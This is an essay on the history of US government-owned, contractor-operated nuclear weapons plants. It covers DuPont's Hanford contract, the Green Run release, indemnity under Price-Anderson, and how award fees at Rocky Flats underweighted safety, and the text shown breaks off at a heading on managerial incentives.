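# Government-Owned, Contractor-Operated Weapons Programmes, Their Indemnification, and the Case of AI

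## What a government-owned, contractor-operated programme is

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) programme, the state owns the site and pays for the work, while a private firm or a university employs the staff and runs the site. The United States has built its nuclear weapons this way since the Second World War. General Electric made plutonium at Hanford, Washington; Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee; and the University of California designed bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

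At American nuclear sites, such a programme runs under a management and operating contract. Federal purchasing rules define this as an agreement under which a contractor operates, maintains or supports, on the government's behalf, a research, production or testing establishment that the government owns or controls and that is "wholly or principally devoted" to an agency's major programmes. According to the Department of Energy's purchasing guide (2007), the name dates from 1983, though the contracts go back to the Second World War. Other federal agencies have used the GOCO form, but in 2007 the Department, which has been responsible for the weapons plants since 1977, was the only one that signed management and operating contracts. Its contractors then had about 100,000 employees, while the Department itself had about 14,000.

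Government ownership with contractor operation matters in a race, where each side hurries because a rival may get there first. Under that pressure, the government decides how much to produce, while the contractor makes many of the daily decisions about how carefully to produce it. The contractor may pay little or nothing for a nuclear accident, because under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 the government pays the damages that its nuclear contractors would otherwise owe to the public.

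### The two alternatives

A state can also hire engineers itself and run a weapons plant with civil servants. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme from the Army in January 1947, considered this and decided against it. It gave two reasons in its January 1951 report to Congress. First, contractors were already running the plants capably when it took over, and switching to government employees might have reduced or even stopped production. Second, whenever it later planned a new project, it reconsidered direct operation and concluded that an experienced industrial firm would do the work faster and more efficiently.

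The Commission was defending its own policy to the people who funded it, and it gave no cost comparison to support that judgement. The 1947 argument also favours leaving existing arrangements alone, and would have justified keeping civil servants at Hanford if they had been running it well at the time.

The other alternative is the contractor-owned plant, which the Commission used for processing uranium ore. Private companies processed the ore in their own mills, and the Commission agreed to buy a set quantity of uranium concentrate at a set price. It based the price on the likely grade of the ore and the likely cost of treating it, plus an allowance for wear on the plant and for profit. The mill owners put up most of the money to reopen plants that had been closed since the end of the war. Owners who ran their mills more cheaply or got more uranium out of the same ore made more profit, and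 any who let costs rise would presumably have made less. A contractor whose costs are reimbursed mostly doesn't face that pressure.

This choice did not exist for fissionable material, meaning the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Commission the only lawful owner of plants that produced it, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Act also gave the Commission title to all such material in the country, whoever had made it. The Commission could therefore run its production plants with either government employees or contractors.

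Congress seems to have thought of contractors as optional. It "authorized and directed" the Commission to produce, or provide for the production of, fissionable material in its own facilities, and let it sign operating contracts "to the extent deemed necessary". In practice, the Commission used contractors nearly everywhere.

### Who does what in a weapons-plant contract

The state owns the land, the buildings, the product and nearly everything the contractor buys. The Supreme Court described this arrangement in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), a tax case about three firms that worked at the government's atomic laboratories in New Mexico. When one of them ordered equipment, ownership passed straight from the seller to the government. Sandia Corporation, which ran a weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, owned no property except $1,000 in United States bonds, its paid-in capital.

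The state also sets output. The 1946 Act required the President to determine, at least once a year, how much fissionable material the Commission's plants should make. The Commission then decided which plants would run and at what level, and when new ones would start. Its local office and the contractor set goals for each plant, the contractor estimated the cost of each unit of work, and the Commission sent back cost ceilings. Contractors had very little say in the overall target, though they had a good deal of say in how to meet it.

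The government decided how much freedom contractors had. The Commission compared its dealings with them to those between a company and its branch offices. A clause carried over from the wartime contracts made all work subject to the approval of the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract. The Commission acknowledged that this clause let it direct a contractor completely or leave it largely alone. It meant to leave contractors largely alone where it could, since it was paying for management as well as labour.

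Operators have tended to describe the arrangement more favourably. Sandia National Laboratories' *GOCO Heritage*, part of the laboratory's own history, says that scientists who work for a contractor are "largely insulated from political pressures" and so can speak out as honest brokers. That may have been true at times, but the insulation lasts only as long as officials choose to keep their distance. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) reports complaints from staff and managers at all three weapons laboratories that the government now simply specified tasks. Officials told the study committee that their rule was "eyes on and hands off".

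The contractor hires the staff and directs their daily work. In the New Mexico case, the government argued that the contractor's employees had no claim against it over labour grievances. The government keeps a veto over who does secret work, because nobody may work with secret material without clearance. Between January 1947 and the end of 1950, the FBI and the Commission investigated about 200,000 people in or around the programme, and some 1,600 of them left before a final decision or failed to get clearance.

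The government puts Treasury money into a special bank account, and the contractor pays wages and suppliers from it, so the contractor spends only federal funds. If the government stops the funding, the contractor may stop work, and the government still owes every bill the contractor properly ran up. Some operators also received a fixed fee on top of costs, though universities generally did not, and later contracts added an award fee that depends on how officials rate the work.

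The government bears the risk of loss on property that the contractor buys for the work. In 1951 the Commission told Congress that it charged the "special risks" peculiar to atomic plants to the government and indemnified its contractors "by various devices and in varying degrees", so the practice is at least six years older than the Price-Anderson Act. However, in the New Mexico case the United States also disclaimed responsibility for torts (wrongs for which a court can award damages) by contractors' employees. These positions are consistent because a person injured by a contractor's employee has a claim against the firm, not the government, and the government then reimburses the firm where an indemnity applies.

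New Mexico wanted to tax the contractors' receipts and purchases, but the federal government argued that these were in effect its own. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with New Mexico. It considered the contractors separate businesses, even though every dollar they spent on the work was federal, because they ordered goods in their own names and ran their own operations with "substantial autonomy".

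### Why the United States chose the form

In 1942 the government had no quick alternative to using contractors. According to the Department of Energy's guide, the federal government had neither the physics knowledge behind the bomb nor the engineering expertise to manufacture it. The Army Corps of Engineers therefore managed the project through its Manhattan Engineer District, recruiting scientists from the universities and turning to industry for people who could design and run a chemical works of unprecedented size. DuPont built and operated Hanford for a token fee. At Los Alamos the government supplied the site, buildings and equipment, and the University of California supplied the employees and managers. Within about two years the plants went from empty land to full operation.

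Speed explains why the government used contractors during the war, but in 1946 Congress had to decide whether to keep this emergency arrangement. The special Senate committee that drafted the new law explained its reasoning that April in a report submitted by Senator McMahon, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717* (1946). The committee had settled on a state monopoly over fissionable material, which conflicted with the country's view of itself as a free-enterprise economy. It wanted to reconcile the two wherever possible, and chose management contracts because they let the government keep the plants and still gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry". The Act also lists stronger competition in private enterprise among its aims, subject to the needs of defence.

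The Commission later took this argument further, telling Congress that contractor operation would prepare the way for ending the monopoly altogether, because firms inside the programme were learning a technology that secrecy rules kept from everyone else. It admitted that an arrangement meant to protect free enterprise was giving a few large companies knowledge their competitors could not get. Its remedy was to bring in more firms when it could. Some contractors also received benefits besides fees. Sandia Corporation took no fee, but it and its parent, the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, received free and irrevocable licences to most communications-related inventions that Sandia's staff made under the contract.

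Industry was ambivalent about the government's atomic project. Time reported in the Commission's early years that many companies had refused to take any part in it. The Commission had asked a committee of businessmen to find out why, and the committee responded by attacking the Commission. A member of the Commission's staff retorted that industry was "drooling" to get hold of atomic processes.

### The main plants and their operators

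Most of what follows concerns six sites. The table lists their main operators during the years of weapons production, and for Los Alamos up to the present.

| Site | Main work | Chief operators |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium | DuPont, to 1946; General Electric, from 1946 to the mid-1960s |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriched uranium | Union Carbide (gaseous diffusion plant), from the war to 1984 |
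| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapon design | University of California, 1943–2006; Los Alamos National Security, 2006–2018; Triad National Security, since 2018 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Plutonium and tritium | DuPont, 1950–1989 |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Plutonium cores for warheads | Dow Chemical, 1952–1975; Rockwell, 1975–1989 |
| Fernald, Ohio | Uranium metal for the reactors | National Lead Company of Ohio, 1951–1985 |

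The kind of operator has changed over time. DuPont and General Electric were manufacturers with large businesses elsewhere. Los Alamos National Security was a company that the University of California, Bechtel, Babcock & Wilcox and URS set up to run the laboratory. The Department of Energy now generally requires a winning bidder to form a separate company for the one site, with a guarantee from its parent companies. When the contract changes hands, the workforce stays and the change is mostly in top management.

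### The form today

Rocky Flats and Fernald have closed, and the Department moved them and some other sites to different kinds of contract for the clean-up. After a review of the rest, it cut its list of management and operating contracts from roughly 52 to 29 by 2007, but contractors continued to do the weapons work.

Pantex, the plant near Amarillo, Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads, is a current example. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. 89233224CNA000004* took effect there on 1 November 2024. The base period runs to 31 October 2029, and the government may extend it three times by five years, so the same contractor could still be running the plant in 2044. The Department estimates the contract's value over the whole term at $30.1 billion. As in 1951, the government reimburses the contractor's costs. It also pays a small fee, between 2.2 and 2.6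 per cent of a cost base, and it alone decides how much of the award portion the contractor has earned. The contracting officer may at any time order the contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for 90 days.

The contract also keeps the old division of losses. It includes a nuclear hazards indemnity, which is the current form of the Price-Anderson cover, and a second indemnity for risks that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The second applies only if the contractor requests it and the Secretary of Energy approves. Most of the government's spending commitments under the contract are limited to funds that Congress has appropriated. The contract names only the two indemnities as possible exceptions to that limit.

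## DuPont at Hanford and Savannah River: how a firm entered the race and left it

Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, traces indemnities like those in the Pantex contract to promises the Army made to its bomb contractors in the early 1940s. Brown, a lawyer, wrote the history for a group of energy contractors. DuPont, a chemical and explosives company that agreed in December 1942 to build and run the plutonium works at Hanford, was among the firms that received such a promise.

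### The bargain of 1942

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Stone and Webster, the engineering firm already responsible for construction, had too much to do and little experience in the field. Groves wanted one company to handle the whole plutonium effort, and he concluded that only DuPont could do it. *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025), a post on the blog Isegoria, reproduces the passage of his memoir that explains why.

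Unlike most manufacturers, DuPont routinely designed and built its own factories. During the First World War it built a plant near Nashville that could make 900,000 pounds of smokeless powder a day, and a town for 30,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Groves met company officials on 31 October 1942 and told them that no other firm could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their taking it.

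DuPont's executives hesitated. The company's scientists were mostly chemists, and its other war work had already left it short of technical staff. DuPont sent a team to review the research at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the University of Chicago group developing the process. On 10 November the company reported that regular production might be possible in 1945 if every assumption turned out favourably, but that the odds were poor.

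Much of this caution came from the size of the scale-up. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plans for Hanford called for roughly a pound a day. These figures come from the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a joint statement that the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago prepared shortly before signing the final contract. DuPont told the government that it would normally have gone through more and longer pilot stages. It also asked officials to compare plutonium with two rival processes before committing themselves. A committee of five, including three DuPont employees, made the comparison in December, and the government then asked DuPont again. The company repeated that it was reluctant but signed a preliminary contract on 21 December.

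The memorandum served partly to justify DuPont's protection from loss, so the company had good reason to emphasise its reluctance. But the government and the university agreed to the same account, which also records the argument that persuaded DuPont. Officials said that the enemy was very probably working on plutonium or something equivalent, and that the only defence would be to have the same weapon. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president at the time, remembered it the same way in 1965. In the Nuclear Museum's *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, he calls the project "sort of a race in a way" and says the company had no real alternative.

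### What DuPont asked for

The government agreed to pay all the costs of the work, including an allowance for DuPont's general administrative expenses. Outside accountants audited this allowance, and DuPont had to return any unspent money. The company also insisted on giving up all patent rights, according to Atomic Archive's copy of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's public account of the bomb project.

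DuPont refused to profit from the contract. After the First World War, critics had called the company a merchant of death and accused it of stirring up war to sell explosives, and its leaders feared facing the same accusations again. Carpenter admitted that the refusal was "not entirely unselfish". The contract legally had to include a fee, so the parties set it at one dollar.

According to Groves, the government paid DuPont its dollar soon after Japan surrendered, and government auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported instead that DuPont waited until about 1950 for the dollar because the contract took so long to terminate.

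The indemnity mattered far more to DuPont than the fee. Carpenter said an accident could have wiped out the company, and the 1943 memorandum suggests why. If cooling water to a reactor stopped for even a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the uranium could burn and spread radioactive smoke. The planners therefore looked for a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles of the operating area. Carpenter recalled that DuPont also prepared to drive some 50,000 people off the property at short notice.

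Ordinary insurance was not available, for reasons Groves gives in another part of his memoir, reproduced in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* (2025). Insurers spread large risks among themselves, so the Army would have had to explain the project to many of them. Even with full knowledge, they could not have estimated how likely an accident was, how much damage it would do or how long the effects would last. Groves had in mind the women who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, whose injuries took years to appear.

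The government therefore took on the risk. It set up a fund for claims that did not arise from a major catastrophe, and left it under DuPont's control so that money would still be there many years later. Officials had to approve each claim before payment. At DuPont's request, President Roosevelt initialled a letter setting out the arrangement, and the company kept a copy. Brown notes that most wartime indemnities depended on the government having funds available, so the President's initials may have had practical value.

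The promise covered DuPont's own mistakes as well as bad luck. DuPont undertook to work as safely as its judgement and the advice it received would permit, but it accepted no responsibility for the results of that judgement, or for what its employees did or failed to do. It argued that some hazards were impossible to measure and that it was taking them on only for the war effort. Such an arrangement risks moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. DuPont would have owed almost nothing if it had run Hanford carelessly, so something other than liability must have made it careful.

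### Who decided what

DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. This suited Groves because it spared him from coordinating a university and a manufacturer, but the Chicago scientists resented DuPont's control at first. DuPont agreed to design and build a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, and the Chicago laboratory agreed to check the design and take responsibility for the physics. Nuclear News (2018) concludes that DuPont was still clearly in charge.

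DuPont's control had limits. At Hanford, Chicago had to review and approve every major technical decision before DuPont acted on it. The government chose the site, supplied the uranium and decided how much plant to build. The first plan was for four reactors, but the contracting officer settled on three after DuPont estimated how soon one, two, three or four could produce enough plutonium for successive weapons.

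The government also set the pace. DuPont was supposed to learn from the Oak Ridge pilot plant how to build the large one, but there was no time to wait for it, so design and construction at Hanford went ahead simultaneously. DuPont understood its main objectives to be speed, certainty of production and safe operation, with cost secondary. The three parties also agreed that secrecy was hurting speed and quality. Engineers and supervisors knew what they had to do but not why, and construction workers knew nothing of the plant's purpose.

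### The spare fuel channels

A Hanford reactor was a block of graphite with aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held uranium slugs, and water flowed past them to cool them. The design in the September 1943 memorandum had about 1,500 tubes, and the loss of as few as 15 of the most critically placed ones might stop the reactor working. The parties also recognised that by-products of the chain reaction might "poison" it by absorbing neutrons it needed to keep going.

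Late in the design stage, two DuPont employees, George Graves and Dale Babcock, told the company's manufacturing director that the reactor would probably fail to reach its planned power of 250 megawatts. They proposed putting more uranium in each channel and raising the number of channels to 2,004, about a third more than planned. In recollections published by the Nuclear Museum, Babcock says that the shield blocks through which workers would load the fuel were just ready for shipment to Hanford, and that the resulting delay proved acceptable. The change had to come before start-up because radioactivity would make the reactor very hard to modify once it had run.

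The first reactor began operating on 13 September 1944. Its power suddenly fell on the 28th, and it eventually shut down, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. The cause was xenon-135, which forms as uranium fission products decay and strongly absorbs neutrons. As xenon built up, it stopped the chain reaction. With the reactor off, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again, but then xenon built up again.

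DuPont's operators overcame the xenon by loading the spare channels. *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, a letter in Physics Today, gives the number in use when the power held steady as about 1,950, well above the original 1,500 and close to the limit of the enlarged reactor. The first irradiated slugs came out on Christmas Day 1944.

Accounts differ over who deserves credit for the extra tubes. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, DuPont installed them over the objections of scientists who thought the company too cautious. Graves usually gets the credit. His colleague Crawford Greenewalt, who later became president of DuPont, said that the margin "saved us". The Physics Today letter instead credits another engineer, Worthington, and describes a one-third margin as normal practice in chemical engineering.

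Graves told a less flattering story in an interview that the Nuclear Museum also holds. He said that the scientists in Chicago kept asking for changes until DuPont's chief engineer said he would accept no more. They then asked for another, the extra tubes, and DuPont had to make it because the plant probably wouldn't have worked otherwise. Graves had little reason to turn down credit that others offered him, so his version deserves some weight. It may be compatible with Babcock's, since DuPont's engineers could have argued for a change that the Chicago calculations supported. If both men are right, the reactor had its margin because the laboratory could check the contractor's design and the engineers were willing to reopen it.

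Under the contract, the government also paid for this caution, including the additional tubes and uranium, and DuPont gained nothing by economising because its fee was fixed at one dollar. The company did risk embarrassment if a reactor failed in the middle of the war, after Secretary of War Henry Stimson had practically told Carpenter that the war depended on DuPont.

However, the spare channels served production, so they are little evidence of how DuPont would have treated a precaution that protected the public but slowed output. Its record on that is worse. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported in 1991 that a panel investigating Hanford had estimated that the site released 450,000 curies of radioactive iodine from 1944 to 1947. About 340,000 of these escaped in 1945, when DuPont was running the site. The 1943 plan allowed spent fuel to cool for two months before chemical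 treatment, which gives radioactive iodine time to decay. By 1949 the common practice was 90 to 100 days.

### The Green Run

General Electric had replaced DuPont at Hanford by the time of the plant's most notorious release. In the autumn of 1949 American scientists detected debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, and the government wanted better ways to find out how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. According to IFLScience's *The Green Run*, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and others met at Hanford on 25 October to plan an experiment in which they would deliberately release a large amount of radioactive gas and practise tracking it.

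The release took place on the night of 2–3 December. Hanford's staff dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers off, which normally removed an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine from the exhaust gas. Roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the stack, according to the report of the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, or ACHRE. The committee's charter attributes the experiment to the Commission and the Air Force.

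General Electric had some say over when the release took place. The company's health division set five conditions that had to be met first, including a layer of cold air close to the ground, according to the National Park Service. But the decision to turn off a working safety system belonged to the government, which owned the plant and was the only body with authority to object. The release did not result from contractor carelessness, and a contractor with a larger stake in the damages would not obviously have changed the outcome unless it had been prepared to refuse.

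The public didn't learn of the Green Run until 1986, and the government acknowledged its intelligence purpose only in 1993, according to Goodman, who studied the government's intentional releases. He adds that it was small compared with the roughly 700,000 curies that Hanford released in its early years. The panel estimated that the 1945 releases alone, a by-product of making plutonium quickly, were more than forty times as large as the Green Run.

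The government's demands changed more between the two episodes than the staff did, so the episodes do not show a careful DuPont followed by a careless General Electric. Some of the same people worked for both firms. Jack Healy, a radiation specialist whom the Department of Energy interviewed about the Green Run in 1994, had worked for DuPont during the war and stayed at Hanford when General Electric took over.

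### Savannah River and the way out

DuPont had said in 1942 that it would leave the weapons business after the war. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford and promised to stay only until 31 October 1946. Groves called this "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint". Secretary of War Robert Patterson pleaded with Carpenter, who politely declined. The government had little to bargain with, because by leaving DuPont gave up only a one-dollar fee and no patents. According to Carpenter, General Electric was very anxious to have the plant.

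DuPont's absence lasted less than four years. In May 1950 the Commission asked Greenewalt, by then the company's president, to consider building new production reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. He wanted full responsibility for design, construction and at least the initial operation, and a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was important to national security. The formal request followed on 12 June, and the company accepted on the Hanford terms, under which the government paid its costs and a fee of one dollar and received all patents. Greenewalt announced the contract in a letter to DuPont's 122,000 shareholders.

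The presidential letter added nothing to DuPont's income and little to its legal protection, but it gave the company an answer to anyone who accused it of seeking out weapons work. Roosevelt's initials had done the same in a smaller way eight years earlier. DuPont seems to have treated its reputation as the one asset the government could not insure. It therefore bargained for control of the work, because it would be blamed for failure, and for public proof that the government had asked it to do the work.

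Reputation disciplines a firm only if outsiders can find out what it does. Hanford's neighbours did not know about DuPont's radioactive releases in 1945, so they could not hold them against the company. At Savannah River, past reactor incidents became public only in 1988. An operator worried about its reputation had a reason to avoid accidents, but secrecy also gave it a reason to keep quiet about them. The government, which owned the reactors, had much the same reasons.

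It's also hard to generalise from DuPont, because few firms would have asked for its terms. It was large enough to do without the profit, and it still remembered the accusations that followed the previous war. A company that had competed for the work to make money might have behaved differently under the same indemnity. General Electric's operation of Hanford doesn't provide that comparison, since it took place in peacetime and under different orders.

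DuPont operated Savannah River until April 1989. The government's authority to sign new indemnity agreements with nuclear contractors had lapsed on 1 August 1987, and Congress renewed it on 20 August 1988. Before the renewal, contractors warned Congress that they would not work for the Department of Energy without indemnity. Brown reports this on behalf of contractors, who had an interest in the warning being believed, but DuPont had made the same demand in 1942, when it had much less to gain from exaggerating.

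The lapse did not cancel agreements already in force, but it would have mattered to a company considering a new term, a decision made well before the old contract ends. Congress had restored the authority about eight months before DuPont left the following spring, however, so a lack of cover cannot by itself explain the departure. The disclosures of 1988 had also made the plant a threat to the reputation that DuPont had worked to protect since 1942. On terms like those of 1950, the company would have lost almost no income by leaving.

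## How the contractors were paid

Unlike DuPont, most operators of the weapons plants earned millions of dollars a year in fees, and how the government calculated those fees affected what their managers focused on.

### Four ways to pay for the work

Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor's profit is the price minus what the work turns out to cost, so the contractor keeps every dollar it saves, whether through better methods or by leaving out a precaution. The uranium mills sold concentrate to the Atomic Energy Commission on roughly these terms. But both sides need a fair idea of the cost to agree on a price, and in 1942 nobody had one for a plutonium plant.

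The government can instead repay the contractor's actual costs, C, and add a percentage, r, of those costs as profit. The contractor's profit is then rC, so it earns more by doing the same job at a higher cost. For that reason, federal agencies may not use this type of contract.

A fixed fee, F, removes that incentive. The government pays C + F, and because the two sides agree on F in advance, the contractor gains nothing by overspending or economising. Such fees are often first set as a percentage, as the current one at Pantex is. This differs from the banned form as long as the percentage applies to an estimate made in advance and the fee doesn't rise with actual spending. The contractor still has a reason to want a high estimate.

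Under a cost-plus-award-fee contract, the government pays C + B + sA. C is the contractor's reimbursable cost, B is a basic fee, A is the largest award available for the period (the fee pool), and s is the share of the pool, between 0 and 1, that officials grant after rating the contractor's work.

The table applies each form to an invented job that both sides expect to cost $100 million.

| Form | Contractor's profit | Profit if the job costs $100m | Profit if it costs $110m |
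|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $105m | P − C | $5m | A loss of $5m |
| Cost plus 5 per cent | rC | $5m | $5.5m |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $5m | F | $5m | $5m |
| Cost plus a $2m basic fee and a $4m pool | B + sA | $2m to $6m, depending on the rating | $2m to $6m, depending on the rating |

Under an award fee, a cost overrun, an accident or a leaking waste drum reduces the contractor's profit only if officials mark the contractor down for it.

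### One award-fee cycle

In *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined EG&G's first award fee at Rocky Flats, for April to June 1991. EG&G had replaced Rockwell as the contractor there in January 1990 and had worked for a fixed fee until March 1991.

The Department of Energy had to have a performance evaluation plan in place before each rating period. The plan listed ten areas of work, such as environmental protection and administrative support, and gave each a weight. The overall score was the weighted sum of the area scores. Five of the ten areas concerned environment, safety and health, and together they carried more than half the weight. The Department had set a minimum of 51 per cent for these areas after GAO criticised its earlier awards.

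The plan also tied the contractor's fee to its score. A contractor rated "satisfactory" kept its whole basic fee, more than $2 million for the three months, but received no award. The award grew as the score rose above that level.

At the end of June, an Award Fee Board of senior Department officials scored EG&G's work in each area. It rated safety, health and quality assurance, which carried 22 per cent of the weight, as "marginal". It listed 29 significant deficiencies and 70 lesser ones, and found that EG&G's managers rarely corrected problems unless the Department told them to. It rated EG&G's work "satisfactory" overall, and so recommended no award.

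The Board advised the fee determination official, the manager of the Department's Rocky Flats office, who made the decision. He could consider the Board's report, EG&G's self-assessment, his own knowledge and anything else he thought appropriate. He raised the score by ten points to "good", which was worth $1,733,300 to EG&G. Under the Department's plan, "good" meant there were no significant deficiencies.

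He didn't dispute the Board's findings. He credited EG&G for its efforts to create a safety culture, although the Board had considered those efforts not effective enough. He also credited it for delivering non-nuclear products on schedule and for better press coverage. He left the scores for the ten areas as they were, so GAO couldn't work out how much safety had counted in the final figure. He told GAO that everything EG&G did at the plant related directly or indirectly to safety.

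He also argued that the Board had measured EG&G against standards that no contractor could have met so soon, given the state of the plant when EG&G arrived. That may well be true, but it is a better argument for writing a different plan than for overriding the existing one. The headquarters office responsible for weapons production had to agree to the award, and did. The Department's safety office objected in writing, but its role was only advisory. GAO looked at a single three-month award, so the case doesn't show how often officials raised scores this way.

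The procedure is similar today. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department that now runs the weapons plants, still considers the contractor's own assessment, according to the *FY2024 KCNSC Honeywell PEMP*, its evaluation plan for the Kansas City plant. The *FY2023 SRS PEMP*, the equivalent plan for Savannah River, describes the dollar values as guidelines and leaves the final sum to the fee determining official alone.

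### What Rockwell earned at Rocky Flats

The Department rated Rockwell's work at Rocky Flats twice a year. GAO collected the scores in *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989).

| Half-year | Overall | Safety and health | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1986 to March 1987 | 91.3, excellent | 87, very good | 94, excellent |
| April to September 1987 | 92.1, excellent | 87, very good | 87, very good |
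| October 1987 to March 1988 | 90.8, very good | 80, moderately good | 94, excellent |
| April to September 1988 | 91.3, excellent | 81, good | Included in safety and health |

In fiscal year 1987, which ended that September, Rockwell earned $8.66 million, or 81.5 per cent of a pool of $10.63 million. In fiscal 1988 its safety score fell and its share of the pool dropped to 79.7 per cent. But the Department had enlarged the pool to $12.52 million, so Rockwell received $9.97 million, $1.3 million more than the year before.

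The lower safety score had little effect on the overall score because environment, safety and health together counted for only 20 to 30 per cent of the total in fiscal 1988. Even if safety had carried all of that weight, a seven-point fall would have taken only about two points off the overall score. If the overall score was a simple weighted average, Rockwell must have averaged between 94 and 96 on everything else in the last half-year. GAO's summary of the ratings doesn't include a separate score for production, which was the plant's main business.

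The weight given to environment, safety and health varied widely between plants. At Pantex it was 10 per cent or less, and the contractor earned 80 per cent of its pool in 1987 and 89 per cent in 1988. At Fernald, the uranium plant in Ohio, it was 50 per cent in 1987. Fernald's contractor was rated "marginal" and then "satisfactory" overall that year, but still received 46.5 per cent of the pool.

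GAO testified in October 1989 that Rockwell had received $26.8 million in award fees over fiscal years 1986 to 1988 (*DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats Do Not Adequately Reflect Environmental, Safety, and Health Problems*, 1989). It concluded that officials had played down safety problems and given more weight to production, and that headquarters had neither reviewed nor approved the ratings. The Department had evidence of the problems from its own inspectors, who had carried out three safety appraisals of the plant since 1986 and made 230 recommendations, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988).

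Part of the explanation may be that Rockwell helped grade itself. A federal grand jury in Colorado spent two and a half years hearing evidence about the plant. The *Colorado Federal District Court Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury* (1992) describes how Rockwell drafted the twice-yearly fee reports, including suggested grades, and how the Department's plant manager adopted them with almost no changes and sent them to the regional office in Albuquerque on the Department's letterhead. A grand jury hears no defence, so these are accusations, and no court tested them at trial.

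At least one of the jury's claims about the fees seems to be wrong, namely that officials left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's bonuses from 1985 to 1989. The Department scored Rockwell separately on the environment in three of the four half-years that GAO examined, and twice gave it 94. One of those 94s covered October 1987 to March 1988, when, according to the jury, Rockwell pumped nearly 30,000 gallons of radioactive and hazardous liquid into a pond that it had no permit to use for that purpose. If the jury was right about the pond, that score bore little relation to what was happening at the plant.

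### The fees and the fine

After the FBI raided the plant in June 1989, the Department withheld Rockwell's award fee for the six months ending that March. The Los Angeles Times (1989) put the fee at $4 million to $5 million. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million, slightly less than the $18.6 million it received in award fees for fiscal 1987 and 1988 alone.

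A House subcommittee similarly calculated that the fine was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned at the plant from 1987 to 1989, the period of the illegal pollution, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. It accused prosecutors of settling too cheaply, which the Justice Department denied. William Hassler, who had worked on the Rocky Flats investigation as a Justice Department lawyer, argued in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions* (1994) that the subcommittee's inquiry was unfair, partly because its counsel had not taken up an offer from Rockwell's lawyers to discuss the case.

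The comparison makes the fine look weaker than it was. Rockwell would have earned most of its fee without breaking the law, so it gained only the extra fee from the violations. Nobody appears to have estimated that amount, and it was probably much less than $18.5 million. But a manager deciding whether to break a rule in 1987 would also have had to consider the chance of never being caught.

A trial might also have cost Rockwell less than the settlement. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Judge Sherman Finesilver, who accepted the plea, noted that indemnity clauses in the contract might have spared the company any fine even if a jury had convicted it on every charge. In *Abraham v. Rockwell Int'l Corp* (2003), a federal appeals court held that Rockwell could charge the Department for its successful defence against environmental criminal charges.

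### What cost reimbursement does to safety spending

A firm working at a fixed price keeps $1 million if it skips a $1 million ventilation repair. Rockwell would have gained nothing directly by skipping such a repair at Rocky Flats, because the government would have paid for it. Cost reimbursement therefore removes one of the most common reasons for a company to neglect safety.

However, the contractor can spend only what the government agrees to fund. If it thinks the plant needs a new waste store and officials refuse the money, it must do without the store or pay for it itself, with little prospect of repayment. The agency's budget therefore limits how safe even a careful contractor can make the plant.

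For example, according to the grand jury, Rockwell mixed radioactive sludge with cement, poured the mixture into plastic-lined cardboard boxes and stored thousands of them outdoors. Many of the blocks never hardened, and in May 1988 one of the boxes leaked. Rockwell told the Department's managers at the plant, who did nothing until April 1989, according to the jury. The Department refused to let Rockwell move money within its budget to reprocess the blocks and turned down a request for extra money to build shelters over them. The jury also found that regional officials told Rockwell to obey the environmental laws but did not budget for the work Rockwell had told them this would require.

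Rockwell had an interest in blaming the budget, because that shifted responsibility to the Department. But the jurors wanted to indict Rockwell and had little reason to excuse it, so their evidence on this point is fairly strong.

The award fee also gave Rockwell a reason to favour production over safety. The budget was fixed, so spending more on safety left less for production, and 70 to 80 per cent of Rockwell's score in fiscal 1988 depended on things other than environment, safety and health. Rockwell couldn't keep what it saved by skimping on safety, but it could move the money and staff to work that earned a higher rating.

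Some of the alleged violations had little to do with money. The jury accused Rockwell of spraying waste water onto frozen fields against the advice of the manager in charge. Rockwell did this partly because it feared how the public would react if the water flowed straight towards two towns' drinking water. A larger safety budget might not have changed that decision.

GAO found in *Hazardous Waste* (1989) that the Defense Department, which also paid private firms to run its plants, generally made them bear the costs of hazardous-waste violations. It paid their fines only when they had asked for help in complying with the law and not received it. This rule puts the loss on whichever side made the bad choice and gives contractors a reason to report problems early.

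### Why a small fee can still steer managers

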